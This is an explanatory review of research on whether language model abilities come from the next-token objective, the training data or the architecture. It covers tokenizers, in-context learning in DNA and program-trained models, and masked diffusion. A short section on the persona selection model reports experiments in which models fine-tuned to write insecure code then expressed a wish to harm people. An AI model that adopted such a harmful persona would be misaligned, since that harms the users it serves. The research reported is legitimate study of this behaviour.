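By the chain rule of probability, a sentence has the same probability whether its words are predicted left to right or right to left, which makes it harder to blame a model's weaknesses on the left-to-right order of next-token prediction. Suppose a language has four two-word sentences: "cat sleeps" with probability 0.5, "cat runs" with 0.2, "dog sleeps" with 0.1 and "dog runs" with 0.2. Reading forwards, a perfect model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and then "sleeps" 5/7, and the product is 0.5. Reading backwards,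 it gives "sleeps" 0.6 and then "cat" 5/6. The product is again 0.5, so the total loss is the same, though it is divided differently between the two words.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for any fixed order, including a random shuffle. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that text and reversed text have the same entropy per token, so the lowest possible loss is the same for both. If models trained on different token orders reach different losses, at least one has not learned the distribution perfectly.

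In practice, the forward and backward losses differ, usually by a little. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models with about 400 million parameters to predict text in each direction, in English and in French. The backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap tended to grow with model size and context length. It also appeared in larger versions of two older architectures, so they think it comes from the data.

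Luo and colleagues object that earlier studies, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues, broke the conditions of the proof, for example by training a new tokenizer on reversed text. The objection seems weak in this case, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same tokenizer in both directions for their main runs and retrained it only as a side check. Luo and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction in their own, stricter experiment. They trained 27 models on neuroscience papers, with equal numbers reading the text forwards, backwards and in a fixed shuffled order. The forward models did slightly better than the backward ones, and the shuffled models did much worse than both. Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to attention, which favours certain positions in a text.

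Arithmetic gives the clearest example of why order matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on lines that gave two prime numbers and then their product. By the chain rule, each line contains 17.64 nats of entropy in either direction, but the computation each step takes can depend on the direction. The forward model reached a total loss of 22.2 nats and the backward model 30.2. The forward model has to multiply, which it learned to do imperfectly. The backward model has to recognise a product of two primes and then factor it, which mathematicians believe is very hard for large numbers. More training would improve the multiplication, but it might never teach a network of reasonable size to factor.

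### The tokenizer and bits per byte

The loss is calculated on tokens, so changing the tokenizer changes what the model predicts. Suppose one model uses six tokens for the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine." and another uses its 25 UTF-8 bytes as tokens. If both give the sentence a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, they predict it equally well, and the total loss is 30 bits for each. But the loss per token is 5 bits for the first model and 1.2 bits for the second.

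Researchers usually deal with this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Both models then have a loss of 1.2 bits per byte. The entropy in the earlier decomposition needs the same correction, because entropy per token depends on the tokenizer as well as the data.

Bits per byte is better than loss per token, but it isn't neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The usual way to build a vocabulary is to merge byte sequences that are common in real text, so choosing tokens at random produces common text more often than choosing bytes at random. When the vocabulary instead consists of every possible block of a given number of bytes, this advantage disappears and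 each untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte.

They also prove that no replacement can fix this completely, because no score can have all three of these properties: giving its best result only to the true distribution, treating models with identical predictions identically, and ranking all untrained models equal. Bits per byte lacks the last one, so when two models use different tokenizers, the gap in bits per byte that an attribution tries to explain includes any head start from the tokenizer.

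The amount of context also affects loss comparisons between models with different tokenizers. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) notes that the first bytes of a passage are harder to predict than later ones. If two models each see 2,048 tokens, the one with longer tokens sees more text, so a larger share of its bytes are easy to predict. The study therefore matched the number of bytes each model saw, rather than the number of tokens.

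### When equal loss hides a difference

Two models with the same loss on the same corpus may not be equally good at other things. The best-known evidence is in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022). They generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they knew exactly, so they could calculate the entropy and train models until the loss had almost reached it. Most of the models were transformers that filled in hidden words, as BERT does. The team then measured how useful each model's internal representations were for a new task, such as classifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure.

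Three things changed the result while the loss stayed almost the same. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models beat smaller ones, by between 2.0 and 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. The training algorithm mattered too, as a comparison on the text generated from an artificial grammar shows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
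|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the new tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table in the last row has the lowest possible loss, because it contains the correct probabilities for every context. Yet a simple classifier given these probabilities did worse on the new tasks than one given the representations of an ordinarily trained network. The network's usefulness for those tasks therefore did not come from learning the correct probabilities.

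Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. No model predicts text perfectly, because text has entropy, so each batch of examples keeps shifting the weights even when the average loss can't fall any further. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this noise moves the model towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, the flatter models also did better on the new tasks.

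These experiments used simplified text and an objective that has since fallen out of favour for chatbots, so they say little about the size of the effect in current models. Later work with next-token prediction supports the main point:

- Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared small models with equal pretraining loss, some of them trained with a method that seeks flat solutions. Those models forgot less of their pretraining when the team fine-tuned them on something else. Using the method only late in training, on a model with a billion parameters, reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.
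- Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. For a billion-parameter model with a long training run, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss. A value of 0.3 gave a higher loss but better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same accuracy, even when one was small and trained for a long time and another was large and trained briefly. On the four hardest tasks, every model performed at chance until its loss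 fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, so equal loss also meant equal divergence. They tested models by prompting, which depends only on the output probabilities. Liu, Watts and Han mostly tested the effects of further training or examined internal representations, neither of which the loss determines. Even models with identical outputs can have different internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that for a broad class of models, under certain conditions, identical outputs fix these representations only up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch.

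Loss can also be a poor predictor of prompted accuracy when models use different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, which differed mainly in their tokenizers. Loss, measured in bits per byte, explained less than a tenth of the variation in GSM8K scores and essentially none of the variation on a grammar test. This is partly because loss depends on the probability a model gives to the exact wording of an answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. In a second set of comparisons, most of the difference in loss between tokenizers came from how readily a model answered in the expected format.

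*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that models with lower loss did better on average, but their ranking by loss didn't quite match their ranking by accuracy. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy is not enough to predict how well post-training will work. It proposes coverage instead, which is roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find one. Loss therefore predicts prompted ability well within one recipe, but much less well across recipes or after further training.

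### What follows from the objective alone

A few predictions hold for any corpus and any network. The first is that training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, where there is enough data to learn them. If 30% of writers make a mistake in some context, the optimal model gives that mistake a probability of 30%. Whether a user sees the mistake depends on how the software chooses tokens, because a program that always chooses the most probable token would never print it.

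The second concerns which errors raise the loss most. On the 70/30 corpus, a model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and "cat" the rest has a loss of 2.073 nats, more than three times the minimum. A model that gives 10% of its probability to words that never occur there, and divides the rest correctly, has a loss of 0.716. Giving almost no probability to a word that does occur raises the loss much more than giving some to words that don't, so the objective favours models that keep some probability on any word that might occur.

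Errors in common contexts add more to the average loss than errors in rare ones. In the cipher experiments of McCoy and colleagues, the same decoding error therefore adds far more at the common shift of 13 than at the rare shift of 12, so a network that can't learn everything lowers its loss more by learning the common shift.

Their other main finding, that models lean towards probable sentences, would not hold for a model with the lowest possible loss. If every shift-12 message in the corpus appeared next to its correct decoding, that model would decode all of them correctly, however improbable the sentence. A model that can't fully decode the cipher gets the lowest loss it can by giving each sentence its probability in the data, conditional on what it did decode. The objective therefore pushes the model's errors towards probable sentences, while data, architecture and scale determine how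 often it has to guess.

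## Keeping next-token prediction and changing the data

The most direct way to find out what the data contributes is to keep the loss and train on different data. In-context learning is a good ability to test this way because Reizinger and colleagues proved that low loss doesn't guarantee it, so something besides the loss must explain why language models have it. Human language is an obvious candidate, since nearly every model known for in-context learning learned from human text.

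### Bursts and rare classes

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a small artificial version of the problem from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label a transformer had to predict.

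Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences it could also find the label earlier in the sequence, because the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label. Chan and colleagues call these sequences bursty. Ordinary writing is also bursty. For example, a surname that is rare in English may appear ten times on one page.

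To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers tested the model on pairs of characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the model learned from context and the less it memorised. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of rare characters. A model usually either learned from context or memorised, and it did both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare. The best results came when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in natural languages.

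Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of the same size. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. None of these networks ever learned from context, even after a broad search over training settings.

The loss in these experiments counted only the label of the last picture, and Chan and colleagues list next-token training among the things still to try. Their result therefore shows how strongly the data can matter under a loss closely related to next-token prediction.

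### What later experiments changed

The contrast between architectures turned out to be overstated. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the burstiness test on 13 architectures, in about 1,500 training runs. All but one learned from context in their best run, including three kinds of recurrent network. The recurrent networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attributed their successes to lucky settings. When half the sequences were bursty, a transformer built like Llama 2 strongly favoured in-context learning but a similar one built like GPT-2 did not, perhaps because they encode position differently. The finding about data held up better, because no architecture learned from context when trained without bursty sequences.

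Training length also mattered. Chan's team had stopped after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues ran much the same setup for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). In-context learning appeared and then faded as the model came to rely on memorised labels instead. The training loss kept falling during this change, so the loss alone would not have revealed it. Deeper networks didn't prevent the fading. More characters and moderately uneven frequencies delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

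A small change to the data can also make in-context learning last. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied how it fades in a two-layer transformer. The model shifted to a hybrid strategy, picking a label from the context but using memory to decide which one. Normally, the context contains a different drawing of the character the model has to label. When the team put the identical drawing in the context, in-context learning persisted.

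Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why the ability comes and goes. They treat training as a choice between two ways of predicting. One of their test cases involves drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose a model trains on sequences from just two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and then sees seven red balls and three blue ones from a new urn.

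- A *memorising predictor* works out which training urn the sequence probably came from. Here the odds favour the mostly red urn by 6,561 to 1, so it gives red a probability of about 0.9 on the next draw.
- A *generalising predictor* counts the colours it has seen and adds one to each count, so that it never rules a colour out. It gives red a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67.

If the new urn is 70% red, the generalising predictor is much closer. But the memorising predictor has the lower loss on the two training urns. Its disadvantage is that it is more complex, because it has to store every urn, while the counting rule stays the same however many urns there are.

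Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favours simple solutions at first and that lower loss matters more as training goes on. With many urns, the model therefore starts by counting and switches to memorising only if training lasts long enough. Their weighted average of the counting and memorising predictors, with three adjustable numbers, matches a trained transformer's outputs almost perfectly without using the transformer's weights. They also found that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

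This theory suggests that large language models have kept in-context learning through trillions of tokens because human text may contain so many different tasks that memorising them all never becomes worthwhile. That is an extrapolation from tiny models, and variety also has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off in which data with heavier tails, meaning more weight on rare cases, helps a model identify the right task but worsens generalisation when training data is scarce.

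### Replacing human text with DNA

Human language shares all of these properties with other kinds of data. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether in-context learning requires training on language. One hypothesis is that distinctive features of language, such as parallel phrasing or the way it builds meanings out of parts, uniquely encourage in-context learning. The other is that language is only a convenient source of data, and that a large enough model would acquire the ability from any sufficiently structured sequences.

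Breslow and colleagues compared the Evo 2 models, which predict the next letter of DNA, with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. They used the Qwen3 base models, so post-training could not explain the results. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports a genomic training set of 9 trillion base pairs. The largest Evo 2 and the largest Qwen3 in the comparison took roughly similar amounts of computing to train.

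The tasks had to be written in an alphabet of four letters, so the team used 100 functions that each turn one eight-bit string into another. Thirty were single operations, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and the other 70 combined two operations. For Evo 2, the team replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters. If 1 is A and 0 is C, the string 10110101 becomes ACAACACA, and its reverse is ACACAACA. Qwen3 received the same strings written with two random digits, such as 7 and 4. A third symbol separated the examples, and the team drew new symbols for every trial. Each prompt gave the model between 1 and 128 examples and a new string, for which it had to produce the whole output.

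| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 22.6% | 29.8% | 41.0% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5% | 19.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

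Much of the accuracy with one example comes from functions that often return all zeros or all ones, which a model can guess. The models improved with more examples, while always guessing the most common output in the prompt did not. Breslow and colleagues describe the gains as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples adds about the same amount of accuracy. The largest Evo 2 gained an average of 3.7 percentage points per doubling, compared with 2.8 for the largest Qwen3. The log-linear description is only approximate, since the largest Evo 2 gained 0.5 points from the first doubling and 6.6 from the last.

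The team also tried a natural genomic task, recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 rose from 48.2% with one labelled example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the team shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell back to chance, at 50.2%. The gains therefore depended on the pairing of sequences with labels, not merely on seeing more DNA.

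These results are strong evidence against the claim that human language is necessary. They don't conflict with Chan's account, which doesn't depend on language. Bursts and rare items occur in many natural sequences, and genomes are full of repeated motifs. But nobody varied the burstiness of Evo 2's training data, so the experiment doesn't show which property of DNA was responsible. Breslow and colleagues accept that the two hypotheses could be combined, with language and DNA sharing whatever statistical features matter.

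### Differences between the two families

Evo 2 improved sharply between 1 and 7 billion parameters and then hardly at all, while Qwen3 kept improving with size. With 128 examples, Evo 2 flipped every bit of a string correctly in 62.5% of trials and Qwen3 in none. Qwen3 did better on rules that depend on a total, such as whether the string has more zeros than ones, and on shifting the string one place to the right.

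Breslow and colleagues also counted how many input bits can affect a function's output. Qwen3 and Evo 2 were both nearly perfect when the output was fixed, and they performed similarly when it depended on one bit. At four bits, Qwen3 fell below 20% while the largest Evo 2 stayed above 40%. When all eight bits mattered, Evo 2 also fell to about 20%.

The paper suggests that Evo 2 may have trouble with shifts because they are rare in DNA. A shift caused by losing a single DNA letter can ruin an entire protein, so evolution rarely preserves such changes and the model would seldom see them. This is a plausible effect of the corpus, but the evidence is limited. The team ran only eight trials per function for each number of examples, so a score of 62.5% means five correct answers.

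The prompts may also have favoured Evo 2, which was trained on long runs of four letters, whereas Qwen3's training data rarely included long runs of two digits. Qwen3 could copy a string easily when arrows and line breaks separated the examples. Its scores also rose sharply whenever the prompts used actual zeros and ones, which had appeared in its pretraining data. The comparison can't establish which family is better at in-context learning, and Breslow and colleagues don't claim it does.

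Differences in architecture make the comparison even harder to interpret. Qwen3 is an ordinary transformer, while Evo 2 uses a design called StripedHyena 2. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, which is built mostly from convolutions. These mix each position with earlier ones using weights that depend on the distance between them. Some convolutions cover only about seven positions, others a hundred or more, and the longest cover the whole sequence. Additional operations let the content of the sequence affect the result. The 7-billion-parameter version also has five attention layers.

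Ku and colleagues compared this design with an all-attention version on 400 billion letters of DNA. The design reached a perplexity of 2.83, against 3.09 for attention alone. Guessing evenly among the four letters would give 4. They report that short convolutions are especially good at recalling several neighbouring tokens at once, which is useful for copying strings of eight letters. Evo 2's advantage on the bit strings could therefore come from its convolutions, its data, or both.

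Evo 2 learned in context without training on human text, which is enough to show that human text is not necessary for in-context learning, whatever the architecture. The result also shows that a pure transformer isn't necessary. It doesn't show that a model can do without attention, because Evo 2 has five attention layers. These may account for much of its in-context learning, since *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites several proofs that attention has an advantage over recurrent designs in recalling and copying earlier items. The result doesn't show that a transformer trained on DNA would have done the same, either. Breslow and colleagues would have preferred to test one, but none existed at that scale.

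### Which other sequences are enough

A follow-up, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026), extended the bit-string test to eight kinds of data. The researchers found in-context learning in models of language, DNA, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences. To rule out lucky guessing, they compared each prompt with one that kept the same inputs and outputs but mixed up the pairs. The correct pairs helped with these six kinds of data, but made no difference in a chess model and helped only slightly in a music model, after many examples.

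Chess games are highly structured, so structure alone is not enough. The difference might come from the game records or from something else about that particular model. Two of the six successes also need qualification. The time-series model was trained partly on synthetic data, and the integer sequences came from a mathematical encyclopedia whose entries already resemble exercises in guessing a rule.

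The follow-up also found that the same tasks tended to benefit from correct pairs in every kind of model except the image model. The team takes this as support for a common mechanism. The pattern may partly reflect the tasks themselves, since copying one bit is easier than counting eight for almost any learner.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used no natural data. It trained two transformers from random weights. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output byte by byte, with the ordinary next-token loss. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first for programs whose output built on what the second had recently been learning. The resulting predictor could learn new tasks from examples in its prompt. Its loss on English, images, speech and music also fell steadily with more compute, although it had never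 trained on any of them.

The choice of artificial data mattered a great deal. Loss on natural data fell much more slowly when the team drew programs at random from a fixed distribution. Text from artificial grammars helped with language-like data but less consistently with other kinds. The team chose some training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, but never trained the predictor on anything a person wrote. This makes it hard to argue that in-context learning depends on human authorship.

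### A regularity that needs people in the data

Other behaviours could not appear in a model trained on DNA instead of English. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, a chatbot may write about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The *persona selection model* attributes this to the people in the training text. A base model has to predict what a particular person would write next in a novel, a speech or a forum argument, so pretraining gives it a large stock of characters, including real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction. On this account, a chatbot's replies come from one of these characters, the Assistant, and post-training narrows down which character that is.

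The narrowing works like Bayes' rule, with pretraining supplying the prior. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest expert and 1% to its being a saboteur. Developers then fine-tune it on an answer containing deliberately insecure code, which an honest expert would write 1% of the time and a saboteur 50%. The probability of a saboteur rises to about a third after one such answer and to 96% after two. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the pattern. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people.

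If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, this spread of bad behaviour largely disappears, since an honest expert might well comply with such a request. The loss and the code are the same in both cases, and the prompts differ by only a few words. In another of these experiments, models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

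The persona selection model makes predictions about language models trained on different human text, though not about Evo 2, because genomes have no speakers. Suppose one model learns only from text written before 1800 and another from modern text, and developers fine-tune both on answers that recommend bloodletting for a fever. In modern text, such advice suggests a crank or someone who means harm, so the modern model's other behaviour should shift towards that kind of character. The older model's other behaviour should hardly change, because in its training text the advice suggests an ordinary doctor. Removing stories about murderous robots from the corpus should also make the Assistant less likely to act like one, and adding stories about well-behaved machines, as supporters of the persona selection model recommend, should help.

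The fine-tuning experiments are only a partial test, because those models had already read modern text and the 19th-century voice was one of many they could adopt. Pretraining from scratch on restricted text would be a better test, and would also make the persona selection model easier to refute. A modern corpus contains so many characters that almost anything a chatbot does will resemble one of them. A restricted corpus with known contents excludes many of those characters. Supporters leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's behaviour.

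### Three meanings of "the data"

When someone says that a behaviour comes from the data, they may mean a particular corpus, human language in general, or any sequence with the right kind of patterns. The findings so far depend on different ones:

| Finding | What it needs from the data | Change it should survive | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 | A corpus where people use one shift far more than the other | New text with the same habit | Text where a shift of 12 is the common one |
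| A chatbot writes as if it were human | Text by and about people | Another large collection of human writing, though the character might change | DNA |
| A model learns a rule from examples in its prompt | Patterned sequences, perhaps with bursts and many rare items | DNA, proteins or suitable program outputs | Sequences without bursts, and possibly chess games |

Only the last row is based on models pretrained on very different data. McCoy and colleagues' Pig Latin counts support the first row indirectly, and the second row relies on the persona selection model.

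The table also shows that the earlier test for crediting the objective was too narrow, because it allowed only human writing as replacement data. A chatbot's human manner could appear with any large collection of human writing, and so pass the test, yet still depend entirely on human language. Anyone who credits next-token prediction itself has to include data that people didn't write or limit the claim to human text. In-context learning also appears after training on DNA, but the chess result means that crediting the objective for it still requires a condition on the data, which nobody has yet stated precisely.

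How much this matters depends on what someone plans to build. A company that will only use chatbots trained on human text can treat both in-context learning and a humanlike manner as likely to persist. A laboratory training a model on proteins can reasonably try putting worked examples in its prompts, but has no reason to expect anything like an Assistant.

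## Keeping the data and changing the objective

The language and DNA models that Breslow's team compared all predicted the next token, so the comparison can't show what a different objective would have done. To attribute a result to next-token prediction, researchers have to change the objective and keep the data the same. They usually switch to a masked objective, which in recent work mostly means masked diffusion.

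### How masked training works

Take the six tokens of "The ferry leaves at nine." again. One step of masked diffusion training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, say 0.5.
2. It hides each token with that probability by putting a placeholder in its place, which might leave "The ___ leaves ___ ___."
3. The network gives probabilities for the hidden tokens, using the visible ones on both sides.
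4. The software adds up the penalties for the hidden tokens, calculated as in next-token prediction, and divides the total by the masking rate.

If the network gives "ferry" a probability of 1/16, "at" 1/2 and "nine" 1/8, the penalties are 4, 1 and 3 bits. They add up to 8, and dividing by 0.5 gives a loss of 16 bits. The division makes up for the visible tokens, which carry no penalty. Next-token prediction penalises every token in every step, while masked diffusion penalises about half of them on average.

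BERT's older masked objective always selects about 15% of the tokens, so BERT isn't trained to fill in a sequence that is almost entirely masked. A masked diffusion model is trained at every masking rate, so it can generate text starting from a fully masked sequence. At each step, it fills in the positions where its predictions are most confident, until no masks are left.

*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that the masked diffusion loss equals the loss from predicting tokens one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Six tokens have 720 orders, and next-token prediction uses only one of them. Switching from next-token prediction to masked diffusion therefore changes which orders the model is trained on. The lowest possible loss is the same for every order, so a difference in loss between real models reflects how hard each order is to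 learn.

### Why the swap also changes the architecture

Next-token training processes a whole sentence at once and makes a prediction at every position. Without a restriction, the network could predict "nine" by copying it from the input. The causal mask prevents this by stopping each position from drawing on later ones. Masked training already hides the answers, so developers usually remove the causal mask. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a conversion of Gemma 3, a small Google model, that kept all the weights but removed the causal mask, added a placeholder to the vocabulary and dropped the one-position shift between input and target.

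Changing the objective usually also changes the causal mask, which is part of the architecture and affects results. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) converts next-token models into masked diffusion models and tests the attention pattern separately. Letting the generated text use context on both sides, while still processing the prompt left to right, lowered perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7 under a matched control.

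Researchers can change the objective and keep the causal mask. *WeDLM* (2025) trains on a masked objective under strictly causal attention by placing the visible tokens ahead of the hidden ones. Similarly, Xue and colleagues trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict tokens in random orders, giving it the position of each token to predict. It learned much more slowly than an ordinary GPT on the same web text.

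The any-order model may learn more slowly partly because one network has to learn so many orders. But a model trained on a single fixed shuffled order also learned much more slowly than a left-to-right model, and one that shuffled tokens only within short blocks fell in between. Left-to-right order evidently suits English, whatever the attention pattern. Making 10% of the training sequences left-to-right even improved the any-order model's loss on random orders.

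Xue and colleagues then kept the any-order objective and compared causal with bidirectional attention. The causal models had higher perplexity. With causal attention, a prediction depends on the order in which the context arrived, so the model has more predictions to learn. For a ten-token text, a causal model has about 9.9 million, compared with 5,120 for a bidirectional one. Averaging the causal model's predictions over several orderings of the same context closed the perplexity gap. These models had at most 350 million parameters, and the team measured only perplexity and speed.

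### An older test with attention held fixed

Comparing masked objectives with each other also keeps the architecture the same. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT-style models on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. One model predicted hidden words in the usual way. Another predicted only the first character of each hidden word. A third predicted the remainder after dividing the sum of the hidden word's character codes by five. A fourth predicted random labels.

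The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict grammatical facts, such as whether a subject is singular, from each network's internal representations. The first-character model scored higher than the ordinary one on five of the nine tests, including identifying the main parts of a sentence (81.1% against 76.9%). It was clearly worse at detecting when a word had been replaced with an unsuitable one (56.5% against 61.7%). After fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, the ordinary model averaged 79.8, the first-character model 76.7 and the random-label model 56.4.

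Alajrami and Aletras take this as a sign that data and model size may matter more than the objective, but they never changed the data, and their objectives are more alike than they seem. To predict that a hidden word begins with "n", a network has to add up the probabilities of "nine", "noon" and every other word that begins with "n", which requires much of the same knowledge as predicting the word. The result shows that a model can learn nearly as much grammar from a coarser target, but it is little evidence about objectives that use the text in a very different way.

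### A controlled comparison from March 2026

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compared the two main objectives. Both models had 12 layers of the same width and trained on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, with the same optimiser settings, for 20,000 steps, or between six and seven passes over the data.

The next-token model reached its lowest loss on held-out stories, 1.589, at step 14,000. It then began to overfit, and its held-out loss rose to 1.622 by the end of training. The masked diffusion model's loss was still falling when training ended, at 3.412. The two losses measure different things, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Training took 107.9 minutes for the next-token model and 113.0 minutes for the masked diffusion model.

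Vicentino generated 1,000 stories from each model. Only 3.3% of the next-token model's stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's. Nearly all of the next-token model's stories began with "Once".

It's doubtful that this shows greater variety. The stories in this dataset very often begin "Once upon a time", so a model that matched the data would begin that way too. One of the printed diffusion samples starts in the middle of a conversation, and another contains "Once upon a time" partway through. This suggests that the diffusion model often produced passages from the middle of a story, where the first words naturally vary. Other measures of variety hardly differed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.275 for the next-token model and 0.297 for the diffusion model. Also, only the diffusion model was sampled with a penalty on repeated words.

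Vicentino acknowledges several other limits, including that each model was trained only once. The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters, mostly to tell the network how much of the text was hidden. Vicentino calls the extra parameters inherent to the method, but Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a masked diffusion model doesn't need that information, so the two models could have been closer in size.

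A study of this size can show that an effect occurs under its conditions, and the next-token model's earlier overfitting should be taken seriously because much larger studies also found it. But the study can't show that the objective caused the effect, because attention and parameter count also changed. Training times were nearly equal for a fixed number of steps on one type of chip, which doesn't show how many steps each model needs.

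### The dispute over repeated data

Researchers began the larger studies because developers may run out of new text before they run out of computing power, and would then have to train on the same text many times. In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models with each objective on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes.

After one pass over 100 million tokens, next-token prediction had a loss of 7.07 and diffusion had a loss of 10.65. But the best diffusion model reached a lower loss than the best next-token model, 3.55 after 500 passes compared with 3.71 after 50. By the fitted formula, the computing power that diffusion needs to catch up multiplies by about 4.5 each time the amount of unique text doubles.

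The team then looked for the cause by changing the next-token models. Neither hiding some input tokens nor randomly switching off attention links helped, but training on 16 different token orders brought the loss close to the diffusion model's. They concluded that training on many token orders explains the diffusion model's advantage.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The key test used token dropout, which hides random tokens in the input, as in diffusion, but still has the model predict the next token. They also tried two ordinary ways of reducing overfitting, stronger weight decay and standard dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training.

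| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.83% |
| Next-token prediction with hidden input tokens | 47.98% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08% |
| Next-token prediction with stronger weight decay | 49.95% |
| Next-token prediction with dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30% |

Hiding input tokens produced almost all of diffusion's advantage, and stronger weight decay and dropout did even better. The comparison is a little unfair to diffusion, because the table has no diffusion model with either.

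Ni and colleagues disagreed a month later. They trained a next-token model with a billion parameters for 96 passes over a billion tokens, hiding a share of the input tokens and testing rates from 10% to 90%. Modest rates helped, but even at the best rate, 10%, the model performed well below a diffusion model. Dropout also helped but didn't close the gap. They attribute diffusion's advantage to the combination of learning to predict tokens in many orders, extra computation, and noise.

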